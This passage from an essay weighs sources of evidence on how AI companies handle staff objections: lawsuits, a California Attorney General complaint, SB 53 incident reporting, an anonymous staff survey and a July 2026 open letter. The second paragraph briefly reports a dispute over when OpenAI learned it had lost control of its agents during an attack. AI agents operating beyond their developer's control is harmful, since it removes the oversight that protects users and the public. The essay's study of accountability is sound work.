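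Documents and testimony from lawsuits rank next. People wrote the documents before they knew how the dispute would end, and witnesses who lie risk prosecution. But only some disputes lead to lawsuits, and each side's lawyers choose what to emphasize. So far, lawsuits have produced the most detailed evidence, including Mira Murati's testimony about Altman.

The complaints that begin lawsuits deserve less trust. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's own report, staff discovered the attack through an internal alert and then told Hugging Face. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications".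 If that is accurate, the state had obtained hardly any of the internal messages that would show who objected to what.

Mandatory reporting could avoid much of the bias, because companies would have to report whether or not anyone was angry. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, and the state's first anonymized summaries are due from January 2027. They will probably reveal more about incidents than about objections, since an objection that leaders accept may prevent the incident. AI companies could also publish the missing figures voluntarily. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for them to release their whistleblowing policies, found that none of the major ones published data on how internal reports turned out, although many companies in other industries do.

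Staff surveys rank lower because the people who answer may differ from those who don't, but surveys are the only way to count the objections that employees keep to themselves. AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees, is running an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what stops people from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. AIWI has promised a report but won't compare or rank the companies, so the results may not explain why OpenAI dominates the public record.

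Letters with many signatures are the weakest of these sources for judging leaders. They show roughly how many employees are worried, including people who have never fought with a manager. But the July 2026 letter was a request to the US government, so it doesn't show how executives answer objections inside their companies. Its anonymous signatures may be more revealing. On the first day, nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, even though Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed openly. Some may have wanted privacy, but others probably feared that signing would hurt their careers.
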